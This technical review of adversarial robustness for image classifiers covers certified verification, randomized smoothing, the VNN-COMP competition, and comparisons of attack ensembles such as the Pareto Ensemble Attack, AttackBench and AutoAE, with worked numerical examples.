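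Interval bound propagation (IBP), the method that requires the least computation, calculates lower and upper limits for each unit, layer by layer. In the two-unit example, x lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 3. The margin is then at least 1.2 + 0 − 3 = −1.8. This bound is valid but far too low, because h₂ reaches 3 only at x = 2, where h₁ is 2, not 0.

Linear bound propagation keeps track of how the units depend on the input. The upper limit for the second unit is again h₂ ≤ ¾(x + 2). For the first unit, h₁ ≥ αx holds for any slope α between 0 and 1. Substituting both into the margin gives

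margin ≥ −0.3 + (α − 0.75)x

Every choice of α gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust α by gradient ascent until the bound is as high as possible.

| Method | Proven lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|
| IBP | −1.8 |
| Linear bounds with α = 1 | −0.8 |
| Linear bounds with α = 0.75 | −0.3 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the second unit | 0.2 |

The slope of 0.75 gives the same bound as the relaxed linear program and doesn't need a linear programming solver. Only the split produces a certificate, and here it also gives the true minimum.

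The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these steps. It uses a graphics processor to compute linear bounds, optimizes the slopes α, and splits on unstable units where the bounds are inconclusive. A second set of adjustable numbers, β, adds the conditions from the splits to the bounds. It also uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

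Without splitting, the bounds are often loose for networks that were not trained for certification. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified ℓ∞ distance was less than half the true boundary distance. If a network withstood every change up to 0.1, for example, the bounds would certify it only up to some distance less than 0.05.

Certified training addresses this by including the verifier's bounds in the loss, so that the network learns weights for which the bounds are tight. Crude IBP bounds work better in training than more precise ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) attributes this to the relative smoothness of IBP bounds, which makes the loss easier to minimize. The best current methods for ReLU networks combine IBP bounds with adversarial examples during training, then certify the trained network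 with branch and bound.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size or design. It replaces the classifier f with a smoothed classifier g. For a picture x, g returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to every colour value in x.

Suppose f predicts deer for a share p₁ of the noisy copies and the next most common class for a share p₂. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

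R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the prediction of g. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible f. Moving the picture by r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The share of deer predictions falls fastest if f predicts deer on only one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. Φ⁻¹(p₁) then falls by r/σ. A move of 0.64 lowers it from 1.28 to 0, which corresponds to a deer share of 50%. By the same argument, the other class's share can rise from 10% to at most 50%, so deer is still ahead after any shorter move.

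The exact shares are unknown, so the defender has to estimate them by sampling. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses 100 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 picture to choose the class and 10,000 more to estimate its share, with an error probability of 0.1%. Even if all 10,000 copies get the chosen class, the sample only establishes that p₁ is above 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 0.80 at the noise level used there (σ = 0.25). Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to 0.95.

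Sampling also makes each certificate slow to compute, since the network has to classify thousands of noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests a faster method on small devices, with 100,000 samples on an Nvidia Jetson board and 10,000 on a Raspberry Pi.

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The original network f may have an adversarial example very close to x even if it classifies most noisy copies of x correctly, so a company that certifies g but deploys f has no guarantee. Fooling f on a single input does not by itself break g, because an attacker must change the most common prediction among the noisy copies to do so.

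Smoothing with Gaussian noise also works poorly for ℓ∞ budgets. For a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.64/√3072 ≈ 0.012, or about 3 steps out of 255. The usual budget of 8 steps requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. To certify that radius with σ = 0.5 and two classes, f would have to predict the same class for 99.97% of the noisy copies.

### Enclosing the best attack

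Running an attack and a verifier on the same classifier gives a lower and an upper bound on the success rate of the best attack. Suppose that out of 1,000 inputs, the attack breaks 300, including those the classifier already gets wrong, and the verifier certifies 550. The other 150 are undecided, so the best attack succeeds on between 30% and 45% of these inputs.

A better attack can only raise the lower limit and a better verifier can only reduce the upper one, so the range can narrow without anyone finding the best attack. If the attack breaks 50 of the undecided inputs and the verifier certifies another 80, the range narrows to 35–37%.

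Both results must be for the same classifier, inputs, norm and budget. The table gives recent figures for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Each row gives results for one network or, for De Palma, the average of six networks trained in the same way.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| De Palma's CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% | 36.40% |
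| SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | no figure in the same comparison |
| AD-CERT's teacher | 73.55% | about 0% | 41.99% |

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* introduces AD-CERT, a method that trains a network partly on IBP bounds and partly on the outputs of a teacher, a network of the same design trained only on adversarial examples. The best attack's success rate against the resulting network is between 63.31% and 64.16%. The lower figure is AutoAttack's success rate, so among the 10,000 test pictures, AutoAttack misses at most 85 that the best attack would break.

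The verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma reports a similar result for his own teacher network, which kept 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack but had no certificate for any of the first 500 pictures. AutoAttack shows that the best attack succeeds against AD-CERT's teacher on at least 58.01% of pictures, but there is no useful upper limit, so nobody can prove that the teacher is more robust than the certified network, though it may well be.

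The highest certified accuracy in the table, 40.39%, and the highest accuracy under attack, 41.99%, come from different networks, so the gap between them does not show that attacks are within two percentage points of optimal. The certified figure comes from SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. De Palma notes that networks of this kind lead at 8/255 and improve further with artificially generated training data, so 40.39% may not be the current record.

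A complete verifier can provide both the upper and lower limits on robust accuracy, because it searches for adversarial examples as well as proofs. Ladner and colleagues list a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 57.19% clean accuracy on which α,β-CROWN certified 35.49% of the test images at 8/255 and ran out of time on 1.34%. The true robust accuracy is therefore between 35.49% and 36.83%. Tjeng and colleagues had already reached a gap of 0.31 percentage points at this budget in 2017, for a network with 107,496 ReLUs, but that network classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly.

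### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs, a property the output should have, and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 competition had 13 programs and 30 sets.

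α,β-CROWN won both times. In the main track of 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Two researchers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

These totals do not give a success rate for ordinary pictures, because the organizers of several image benchmarks removed cases that a simple verifier could prove, and other problems concern aircraft controllers, power grids or databases. Parameter count is also a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow changes to only one pixel.

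Much smaller networks can be harder to verify if the attacker may change every pixel. For a new set of problems, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six seven-layer networks trained for certification, using 10,000 images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 cases undecided. The undecided share was 14.33% for one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 2/255, but only about 1.3% for the two CIFAR-10 networks trained for 8/255, so a larger budget does not necessarily make verification harder.

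A certificate can also be wrong if the program that produced it makes an error. The competition counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 955 for a new program with a late bug. One set of problems tests for such errors with 100 networks that encode 3SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. The organizers know in advance which formulas have solutions, so they can catch a false proof even if no competing program finds the counterexample.

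### Rounding at the boundary

Verifiers usually model networks in exact real arithmetic, but computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A network adds up thousands of products, and different software or hardware may add them in a different order. If two classes have almost the same score, the order can change which class the network predicts.

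Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem. With a budget of 8 steps, one program could correctly prove that no adversarial example exists within that budget, while another could submit an example at 8.00001 steps and also count as correct.

Under the revised rule for 2026, the counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organizers then run the network on it with a fixed version of the reference program ONNX Runtime. If the output is an exact violation, the counterexample is correct and refutes any program that claimed a proof. If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the program that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against any other program's proof.

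Suppose a verifier finds a picture of a deer and calculates a horse score 0.00002 above the deer score, while the reference program calculates a horse score 0.00003 below it. The picture is an adversarial example for the verifier's version of the network but not for the reference version. Specifying which software to use makes the competition's decision repeatable, but as Ladner and colleagues acknowledge, the decision still depends on the implementation.

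The same problem affects certificates. A proof about exact arithmetic may fail for the program that classifies the pictures if the proven margin is smaller than the rounding error. Some verifiers account for this. PyRAT, which came third, is designed to keep its bounds valid despite rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. With other verifiers, a user can require the proven margin to exceed a limit on the rounding error, rather than just be positive.

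## A comparison of 576 attacks and the Pareto Ensemble Attack

Verifiers rarely finish on large, accurate classifiers, so evaluators have to rely on heuristic attacks and need to know which one to run. In 2022, Sheatsley and colleagues tried to determine by experiment whether an optimal attack exists. They built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts, found that none was best at every budget, and concluded that the optimal attack is an ensemble. They published the work in 2023 at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

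### Surfaces and travelers

At each step, an attack such as PGD computes a direction in which to change the image, then changes it. Sheatsley and colleagues call the components that compute the direction the surface, and the components that make the change the traveler.

| | Component | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Loss | cross-entropy, DLR, Carlini–Wagner loss, or just the true class's score |
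| Surface | Saliency map | JSMA's, DeepFool's, or none |
| Surface | Norm | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ |
| Traveler | Random start | yes or no |
| Traveler | Change of variables | yes or no |
| Traveler | Optimizer | plain gradient steps, Adam, APGD's, or FAB's |

An attack combines one choice from each row, which gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 attacks, or 192 for each norm.

The Carlini–Wagner loss is the size of the change plus a constant c times the margin between the true class's score and the highest other score. The margin counts as zero once the prediction is wrong. A saliency map reweights the gradient by a rule about which pixels matter. JSMA, an older ℓ0 attack, ignores any pixel that moves the true class's score in the same direction as the combined scores of the other classes. DeepFool, an ℓ2 attack, treats the boundary with each other class as flat and moves the input toward the nearest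 one.

The norm component turns the result into a step. For the linear classifier with weights (3, −4), the direction that raises the loss is (−3, 4). The ℓ∞ option keeps only the signs, (−1, 1), and the ℓ2 option scales the direction to length 1, (−0.6, 0.8). The ℓ0 option changes only the value with the largest gradient, which gives (0, 1).

The traveler's random start is the one PGD uses. The change of variables writes each altered pixel as ½(tanh w + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so the attack can change w freely without clipping pixels. Adam, a common optimizer for training networks, adapts the step size separately for each value. APGD's optimizer shrinks its steps and adds part of the previous step to each new one. FAB's optimizer moves back toward the original picture whenever it has found a misclassified one.

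PGD, for example, combines cross-entropy loss, the ℓ∞ norm, a random start and plain gradient steps, with no saliency map or change of variables. Replacing its loss with DLR and its optimizer with APGD's gives APGD-DLR. Eight of the 576 combinations correspond to published attacks, and Sheatsley and colleagues count the other 568 as new.

### Adding seconds to a norm

The budget that Sheatsley and colleagues use combines the size of the change with the computing time T:

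B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θ · T

The larger the weight θ, the more time matters to the attacker. At θ = 0, time doesn't matter, as in the usual threat model. The experiments use values of θ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1.

Time matters to some attackers. JSMA and DeepFool, for instance, need the gradient of every class's score, not just of one loss, and a comparison based only on the norm ignores the extra time this takes. But distance and time have no common unit, so θ has to convert between them.

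Suppose attack A finds a change of size 0.22 in 0.10 seconds, and attack B finds one of size 0.24 in 0.05 seconds. At θ = 0.5, size plus θ times time is 0.270 for A and 0.265 for B, so B is better. With the same θ on a computer four times as fast, the sums are 0.233 for A and 0.246 for B, so A is better. If the evaluator measured time in minutes and kept θ at 0.5, time would add less than 0.001 to either sum. Sheatsley and colleagues ran all their attacks in one framework on the same machine, so their comparison between attacks is fair, but a value such as θ = 2 has no fixed meaning elsewhere.

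A useful attack may also never have the lowest weighted sum. Suppose three attacks find changes of size 0.20, 0.25 and 0.26 in 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 seconds respectively. The second never has the lowest sum, because it beats the first only if θ is above 1 and the third only if θ is below ⅓. Yet an attacker who may change the picture by at most 0.25 and has 0.05 seconds can use only the second. Separate limits on distance and computation avoid both problems, and the later benchmarks by Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues use them. To limit computation, both cap the number of forward and backward passes through the network, which does not depend on the speed of the computer.

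### The Pareto Ensemble Attack

The Pareto Ensemble Attack (PEA) picks, for each budget b, the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy:

PEA(b) = the attack a in the pool that minimizes Acc(f(xₐ), y), subject to B(p, θ, xₐ) ≤ b

Here xₐ are the adversarial examples that attack a produces, and Acc is the share of them that the classifier f still labels correctly. The PEA's robustness curve is therefore the lower envelope of all the curves in the pool. The formula selects one attack for the whole test set at each budget. Choosing an attack separately for each picture could lower the accuracy further.

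Sheatsley and colleagues then rank each attack by the area between its curve and the PEA's. A small area means that the attack stays close to the best in the pool across the whole range of budgets. Here is an invented example with three attacks:

| Accuracy left at a budget of | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Total gap to the PEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 70% | 20% | 5% | 30 points |
| Attack 2 | 60% | 45% | 30% | 70 points |
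| Attack 3 | 40% | 35% | 30% | 40 points |
| PEA | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0 |

Attack 1 ranks first even though it is the worst of the three at the smallest budget. If the budgets stopped at 0.2, attack 3 would rank first, with a gap of 15 points against 30. The ranking therefore depends on which budgets the evaluator includes. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge that their measure favours attacks that do consistently well over those that excel at particular budgets.

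The attacks would rank in the same order without the PEA. Its curve lies on or below every other curve, so using it as the baseline subtracts the same area from each attack's total. The PEA adds only an estimate of how far each attack falls short of the pool as a whole.

### Results on MNIST

Sheatsley and colleagues ran the attacks against normally and adversarially trained networks on seven datasets. Three contain images (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). Of the other four, two contain network traffic, one describes phishing websites, and one holds features from the computer memory of malware and harmless programs. These four have only 41 to 58 values per input. All the attacks were untargeted and white-box. Each ran for 1,000 iterations in each of ten trials, though most converged in under 100 iterations.

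No single attack reduced the classifier's accuracy the most at every budget. The detailed comparison with known attacks is for MNIST and ignores computing time. It compares attacks by the smallest budget, on a normalized scale, at which each reduced accuracy below 1%.

| | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best known attack | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner | APGD-DLR |
| Its rank among 192 attacks | 30 | 69 | 17 |
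| Its budget | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Budget of the top-ranked new attack | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Reduction | 41% | 50% | 8% |
| Loss of the new attack | DLR | DLR | cross-entropy |
| Saliency map of the new attack | none | none | DeepFool's |
| Optimizer of the new attack | Adam | APGD's | APGD's |

None of the three new attacks uses a random start or a change of variables. In ℓ0, a random start is a serious handicap because it alters most pixels before the attack begins. Every successful ℓ0 attack with a random start needed a budget of at least 0.60.

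The 50% reduction in ℓ2 is the least convincing of the three because it was measured against a weakened version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. The original attack searches for a good value of c for each picture. Sheatsley and colleagues fixed c at 1, because the search would have made the attack too slow for a comparison that counts time. If c is too small, the attack stops before it changes the prediction. Suppose the true class leads by 2 and each unit of ℓ2 change reduces the lead by 0.5. The attack then minimizes r² + c · (2 − 0.5r), where r is the size of the change, until the lead is gone. With c = 1, it settles at r = 0.25, where the prediction is still correct. It needs c = 16 to reach the boundary at r = 4.

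The results for DeepFool and FAB show a problem with the 1% threshold. Both attacks reduced accuracy steeply with almost no change to the pictures, and Sheatsley and colleagues call them clearly superior on the plots. But neither brought accuracy below 1%, so both count as needing an infinite budget and rank 136th and 137th. Sheatsley and colleagues call the threshold a crude measure, which is one of their reasons for preferring the area.

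Some of the 568 attacks counted as new are also close to existing ones. One that ties for first place in ℓ2 has the same components as APGD-DLR, except that it uses the ℓ2 norm instead of ℓ∞. APGD already had an ℓ2 version, which Cinà and colleagues later tested in its original implementation. Sheatsley and colleagues note that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner also have versions for other norms, which they did not implement.

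### How far the rankings carry over

An evaluator would like to find the best attack once and use it everywhere. To see whether this is possible, Sheatsley and colleagues ranked all 576 attacks by area in each setting and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

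- **Threat models.** Rankings carried over fairly well within a norm but not between norms, least of all between ℓ0 and ℓ∞. Giving weight to time changed the ℓ0 rankings sharply and the ℓ2 rankings gradually, but hardly affected those for ℓ∞.
- **Datasets.** In ℓ∞, the rankings for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST agreed almost perfectly, as did those for the two network traffic datasets. The CIFAR-10 rankings did not match those of any other dataset under any norm.
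- **Robust models.** Adversarial training changed the ℓ2 rankings substantially. The ten best ℓ2 attacks on the normal MNIST model, with time ignored, had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on the robust one.

If the two MNIST rankings were unrelated, the median rank would be around 288, so the top ten attacks on the normal model did worse than chance on the robust one. However, attacks near the top tend to share components, so the ten are not independent. Ranks also exaggerate small differences. If hundreds of attacks leave the model with nearly the same accuracy, one can fall from 5th to 445th place while its success rate barely changes.

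Sheatsley and colleagues also compared the components, using 1,690 statistical tests on the normal models. Each test checked whether one option beats another under some condition, such as Adam against plain gradient steps on MNIST. About 90% of the tests gave significant results, even with a threshold adjusted for the number of tests. All 86 significant results about the change of variables favored leaving it out. Adam did better in half of the 503 significant comparisons of optimizers, and a random start helped in 51 of 83. Using only the true class's score did better in 47% of the comparisons of losses, ahead of cross-entropy with 34%.

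These tests measure how often one option beats another but not by how much, so they are a poor guide to building the strongest attack. For example, APGD's optimizer won only 16% of the optimizer comparisons, but the top-ranked MNIST attacks in ℓ2 and ℓ∞ both use it.

Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairs on the robust CIFAR-10 model, 45 percentage points more than on the normal one. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy benefits because it was also the loss used in adversarial training. But the pool of attacks included only the untargeted form of DLR. Croce and Hein's targeted form reduced accuracy more than cross-entropy did on all three CIFAR-10 classifiers discussed earlier.

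### From "none of the 576" to "an ensemble"

The argument for the ensemble has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An attack is optimal for a threat model if, at every budget, it leaves accuracy at least as low as any other attack does.
2. None of the 576 attacks does this.
3. An ensemble that uses the best of them at each budget does.
4. So the optimal attack is best described as an ensemble.

The first premise is a reasonable definition, and with θ = 0 the exact minimum-norm attack provably meets it for any given norm. The pool does not include that attack. All 576 attacks are gradient-based heuristics, and an attack outside the pool could succeed even if all of them fail. So the second premise, though true, does not support the conclusion.

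*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) gives an optimal attack algorithm for nearest-neighbour classifiers and ensembles of decision trees. Like the brute-force attack on ReLU networks, it searches region by region. These classifiers assign the same label throughout each region, so the algorithm finds the point nearest the original input in every region with a wrong label and keeps the closest. Three trees with 8 leaves each produce at most 8³ = 512 regions, which are easy to search, but a hundred such trees could produce 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to search.

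Under the second premise, an attack counts as not optimal even if it matches the PEA at every budget except one, where it leaves accuracy 0.1 points higher. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the premise whether the best single attack falls short of the PEA by 0.1 points or by 20.

The third premise holds only within the pool of attacks compared. Sheatsley and colleagues call their definition of optimality "relative to the attacks considered" and distinguish it from provably worst-case examples and certified robustness.

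An ensemble is a more natural answer when time counts toward the budget, because a quick heuristic may then beat a slow exact search. But the PEA's budget includes only the time of the attack it selects, and an attacker who doesn't know in advance which attack that is has to try them all. If each takes 0.05 seconds, running all 576 takes 28.8 seconds and adds 14.4 to the budget at θ = 0.5, far more than the typical distances on MNIST. Attackers could avoid this by learning from other models which attack to choose, but attack rankings change between normal and robust models, so the choice can be badly wrong.

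The experiments better support the practical advice that Sheatsley and colleagues draw from them, which is to choose attacks that suit the domain and threat model and to consider attacks other than the few in common use.

### Later tests

The two larger benchmarks published since then did not rerun the 576 attacks, but their results are relevant to the findings. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 published attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per picture. An attack would score 100% if it matched the smallest change found by any attack in the pool on every picture. None did, which is consistent with the 2022 result.

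Some attacks came close, however. In ℓ0, σ-zero scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet. In ℓ∞, targeted APGD scored 97.6% and 99.2%. The best CIFAR-10 scores in ℓ1 and ℓ2 were lower, at about 93%. So a single well-chosen attack can do nearly as well as a large pool under some norms, at least on average over a few models.

The best attack again differed between norms, but under three of the four norms the same attack was best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is more encouraging than the 2022 finding that CIFAR-10 rankings matched those of no other dataset. The two results are compatible because CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both contain colour photographs, whereas the 2022 study compared CIFAR-10 with handwritten digits, clothing and non-image data.

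The evidence on components has changed more. Cinà and colleagues found that the best attacks only occasionally used Adam or momentum. Nearly all the top-ranked attacks set the length of each step independently of the gradient's size, and none kept the step size fixed. The 2022 experiment could not have detected an advantage from separating step length from gradient size, because the norm component rescales the gradient in all 576 attacks.

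A list of components may not determine how well an attack performs, either. On CIFAR-10 in ℓ1, the original APGD implementation scored 90.9%, while the one in ART, a widely used software library, scored about 26%. ART's version made five random starts by default instead of one. Random starts can help an attacker with plenty of time, but here they used up the permitted passes before the attack had tried smaller budgets.

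The 576 attacks also leave out newer designs. Each of them optimizes a single loss, whereas *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimizes several at once. Adding sets of losses as options would multiply the number of combinations, and any of the new attacks could lower the PEA's curve.

Scionis and colleagues, who hold that no single attack will do equally well on all inputs and models, tested whether a combination of attacks chosen on some models carries over to others. They selected combinations using 17 CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, and then ran them on 13 other models. On the score that Cinà and colleagues introduced, the averages for the two groups of models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points under every norm and limit.

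Combinations of attacks thus seem to carry over much better than the rankings of single attacks did in 2022. But the test was easier in two ways. Some of the 13 models came from the same research groups as models among the 17, and all 30 were defended models, whereas Sheatsley and colleagues saw the large change in rankings between a normal model and a robust one.

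## Taking the best result per input from a pool of attacks

The Pareto Ensemble Attack of Sheatsley and colleagues chooses one attack for the whole test set at each budget. An evaluator who has already run every attack in a pool can do better by keeping, for each picture, the smallest change that any of them found:

d_pool(x) = the minimum of dₐ(x) over all attacks a in the pool

The attack frontier is the robustness curve computed from these distances. Suppose attack A finds adversarial changes of size 1 and 3 on two pictures, and attack B finds changes of size 3 and 1. At a budget of 1, each attack breaks a different picture and leaves 50% accuracy. The PEA selects one of the two attacks, so it also leaves 50%, and it does not reach 0% until the budget is 3. The frontier is already at 0% at a budget of 1, because both pictures have a known adversarial example of that size.

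For any pool and any budget,

true robust accuracy ≤ attack frontier ≤ PEA ≤ accuracy under any single attack in the pool

The frontier and the PEA meet at a given budget only if a single attack breaks every picture that any attack in the pool breaks. AutoAttack also counts a picture as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, but only at one budget.

A white-box attacker can also take the best result for each input, because they can check which altered pictures fool the classifier before submitting one. They need enough compute to run every attack in the pool, though.

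### AttackBench

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to measure how close each attack comes to the frontier under equal conditions. A wrapper around the model counts each attack's forward and backward passes. After an attack has used its 2,000 passes for a picture, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but gets no new information. The wrapper also stores the smallest adversarial change each attack finds, since some attacks return only their last one.

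For fixed-budget attacks such as APGD, AttackBench doubles the perturbation budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has both a failure and a success, then runs a binary search between them. With ten runs per image, each run gets about 200 passes, or 100 gradient steps.

The optimality score compares areas under robustness curves:

score(a) = (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under a) / (ρ(0) · ε₀ − area under the frontier)

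Here ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the frontier scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%. For example, suppose two attacks find these distances on four correctly classified pictures:

| | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Area up to ε₀ = 8 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
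| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.00 | 92% |
| Attack B | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 5.75 | 69% |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.75 | 100% |

The area is the average distance, with distances above 8 counted as 8. Clean accuracy is 100%, so A's score is (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75) = 92%.

A's miss on the fourth picture doesn't lower its score, because the score doesn't count anything beyond ε₀. The score also depends heavily on the picture that is hardest to break. If we add a fifth picture on which both attacks find a change of size 50, ε₀ rises to 50, A's score rises to 98% and B's to 97%, even though neither attack has improved on the first four pictures. A high score can mean that the attack is good or that a few pictures are very hard to break.

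The 102 implementations count versions for different norms separately. Cinà and colleagues report 815 experiments, although the counts they give for CIFAR-10 (510) and ImageNet (140) add up to 650. The best average scores were:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98.0% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | DDN, at least 98.1% |
| ℓ∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

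σ-zero, PDPGD and DDN are minimum-norm attacks. Two of the five CIFAR-10 models account for most of DDN's shortfall in ℓ2. It scored 88.7% on a network trained for certification and 83.2% on one whose defense makes gradients unreliable, but at least 96.6% on the other three. The ImageNet set has no models of those two kinds, which may be why the scores there are higher. Other attacks vary more. ALMA, another minimum-norm attack, scored 98.9% in ℓ2 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network and 37.6% on the one with unreliable gradients. An evaluator who picked it for its results on the first network would greatly overestimate the robustness of the second.

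An attack's score also depends on its implementation. APGD's much lower score in the ART library is one example. In another, on ImageNet, the original APGD code scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97.0%. The original used cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used DLR. Readers therefore learn little from an APGD score unless the evaluator also names the implementation and its settings.

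### Dividing a fixed number of queries among attacks

Running a whole pool takes a lot of compute, and much of the work is redundant because attacks tend to break the same pictures. Marro and Lombardi tested how many of their seven attacks they needed to predict the true boundary distance. On MNIST, a straight line fitted to the best results of three attacks explained 98.8% of the variation in the true distances, compared with 99.2% for all seven. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 93.5% and 99.7%. Dropping random noise and the one-step gradient attack made almost no difference. They concluded that the choice of attacks matters more than the number. However, they measured how well the pool's results predict the true distances, so a pool that overestimated every distance by exactly 10% would get a perfect score.

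In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) automated the choice of attacks for a single perturbation budget. Their program, AutoAE, starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds the attack and number of iterations that fool the classifier on the most additional images per iteration.

Suppose attack X breaks six of ten pictures in 100 iterations, Y breaks five in 50, and Z breaks three in 100. AutoAE picks Y first because it breaks the most pictures per iteration, at 0.1. If Y breaks four of X's six pictures but none of Z's three, then X would add two pictures and Z would add three in the same number of iterations. AutoAE therefore picks Z next, even though X breaks twice as many pictures on its own.

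An attack never adds more to the success rate of a large ensemble than it would to that of a smaller part of the ensemble. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE's greedy method achieves a success rate of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best that any ensemble from the same pool could achieve in the same number of iterations. If the best ensemble broke 60% of the pictures, AutoAE's would break at least about 38%. The guarantee is weak, and it applies only to attacks in the pool and to the classifier and pictures used to build the ensemble.

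In practice AutoAE did much better than that. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, each on a single CIFAR-10 model, and ran them unchanged against 45 defenses from RobustBench. On 29 of them, accuracy under AutoAE was lower than in any earlier evaluation. The improvements were small, however. On the ten highest-ranked CIFAR-10 defenses in ℓ∞, AutoAE lowered AutoAttack's figures by only 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points. Either AutoAE and AutoAttack were both close to the worst case on these defenses, or they missed the same adversarial examples. The second explanation is plausible because several of AutoAE's candidate attacks came from AutoAttack.

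Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) extended the greedy method from one budget to the whole robustness curve. Their pool contains seven minimum-norm solvers, including a new version of APGD that shrinks its search radius after each success and widens it after each failure. The pool includes an ordinary run of each solver, runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes and, for most solvers, five random restarts. Each run may use up to 1,000 queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass.

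The program first records how the distances found by every run shrink as it spends more queries. It then divides a total number of queries as follows:

1. Start with no queries for any run.
2. For each run, consider raising its allocation to a higher multiple of 100.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise the ensemble's average optimality score on 17 training models, and divide the gain by the added queries.
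4. Make the increase with the highest ratio, and repeat from step 2 until the queries run out or nothing improves the score.

The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture, and each contains the smaller ones. In ℓ∞, the 4,000-query ensemble uses 2,400 queries for the new APGD with DLR, 800 for the same attack with cross-entropy and 800 for FMN, another minimum-norm attack. Only the 12,000-query ensemble includes PDPGD. In ℓ1, FMN's main run gets 100 queries, because more would rarely improve on the other attacks' results. Giving every attack the same number of queries, as AttackBench does, would waste most of FMN's share.

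### Comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 defenses that they had not used to build them, with 1,000 pictures each. AutoAttack gives no distances, so they estimated its curve from runs at ten budgets per model. The table compares the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenses on which its optimality score was at least as high | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
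| Defenses on which it left no more accuracy at the standard budget | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
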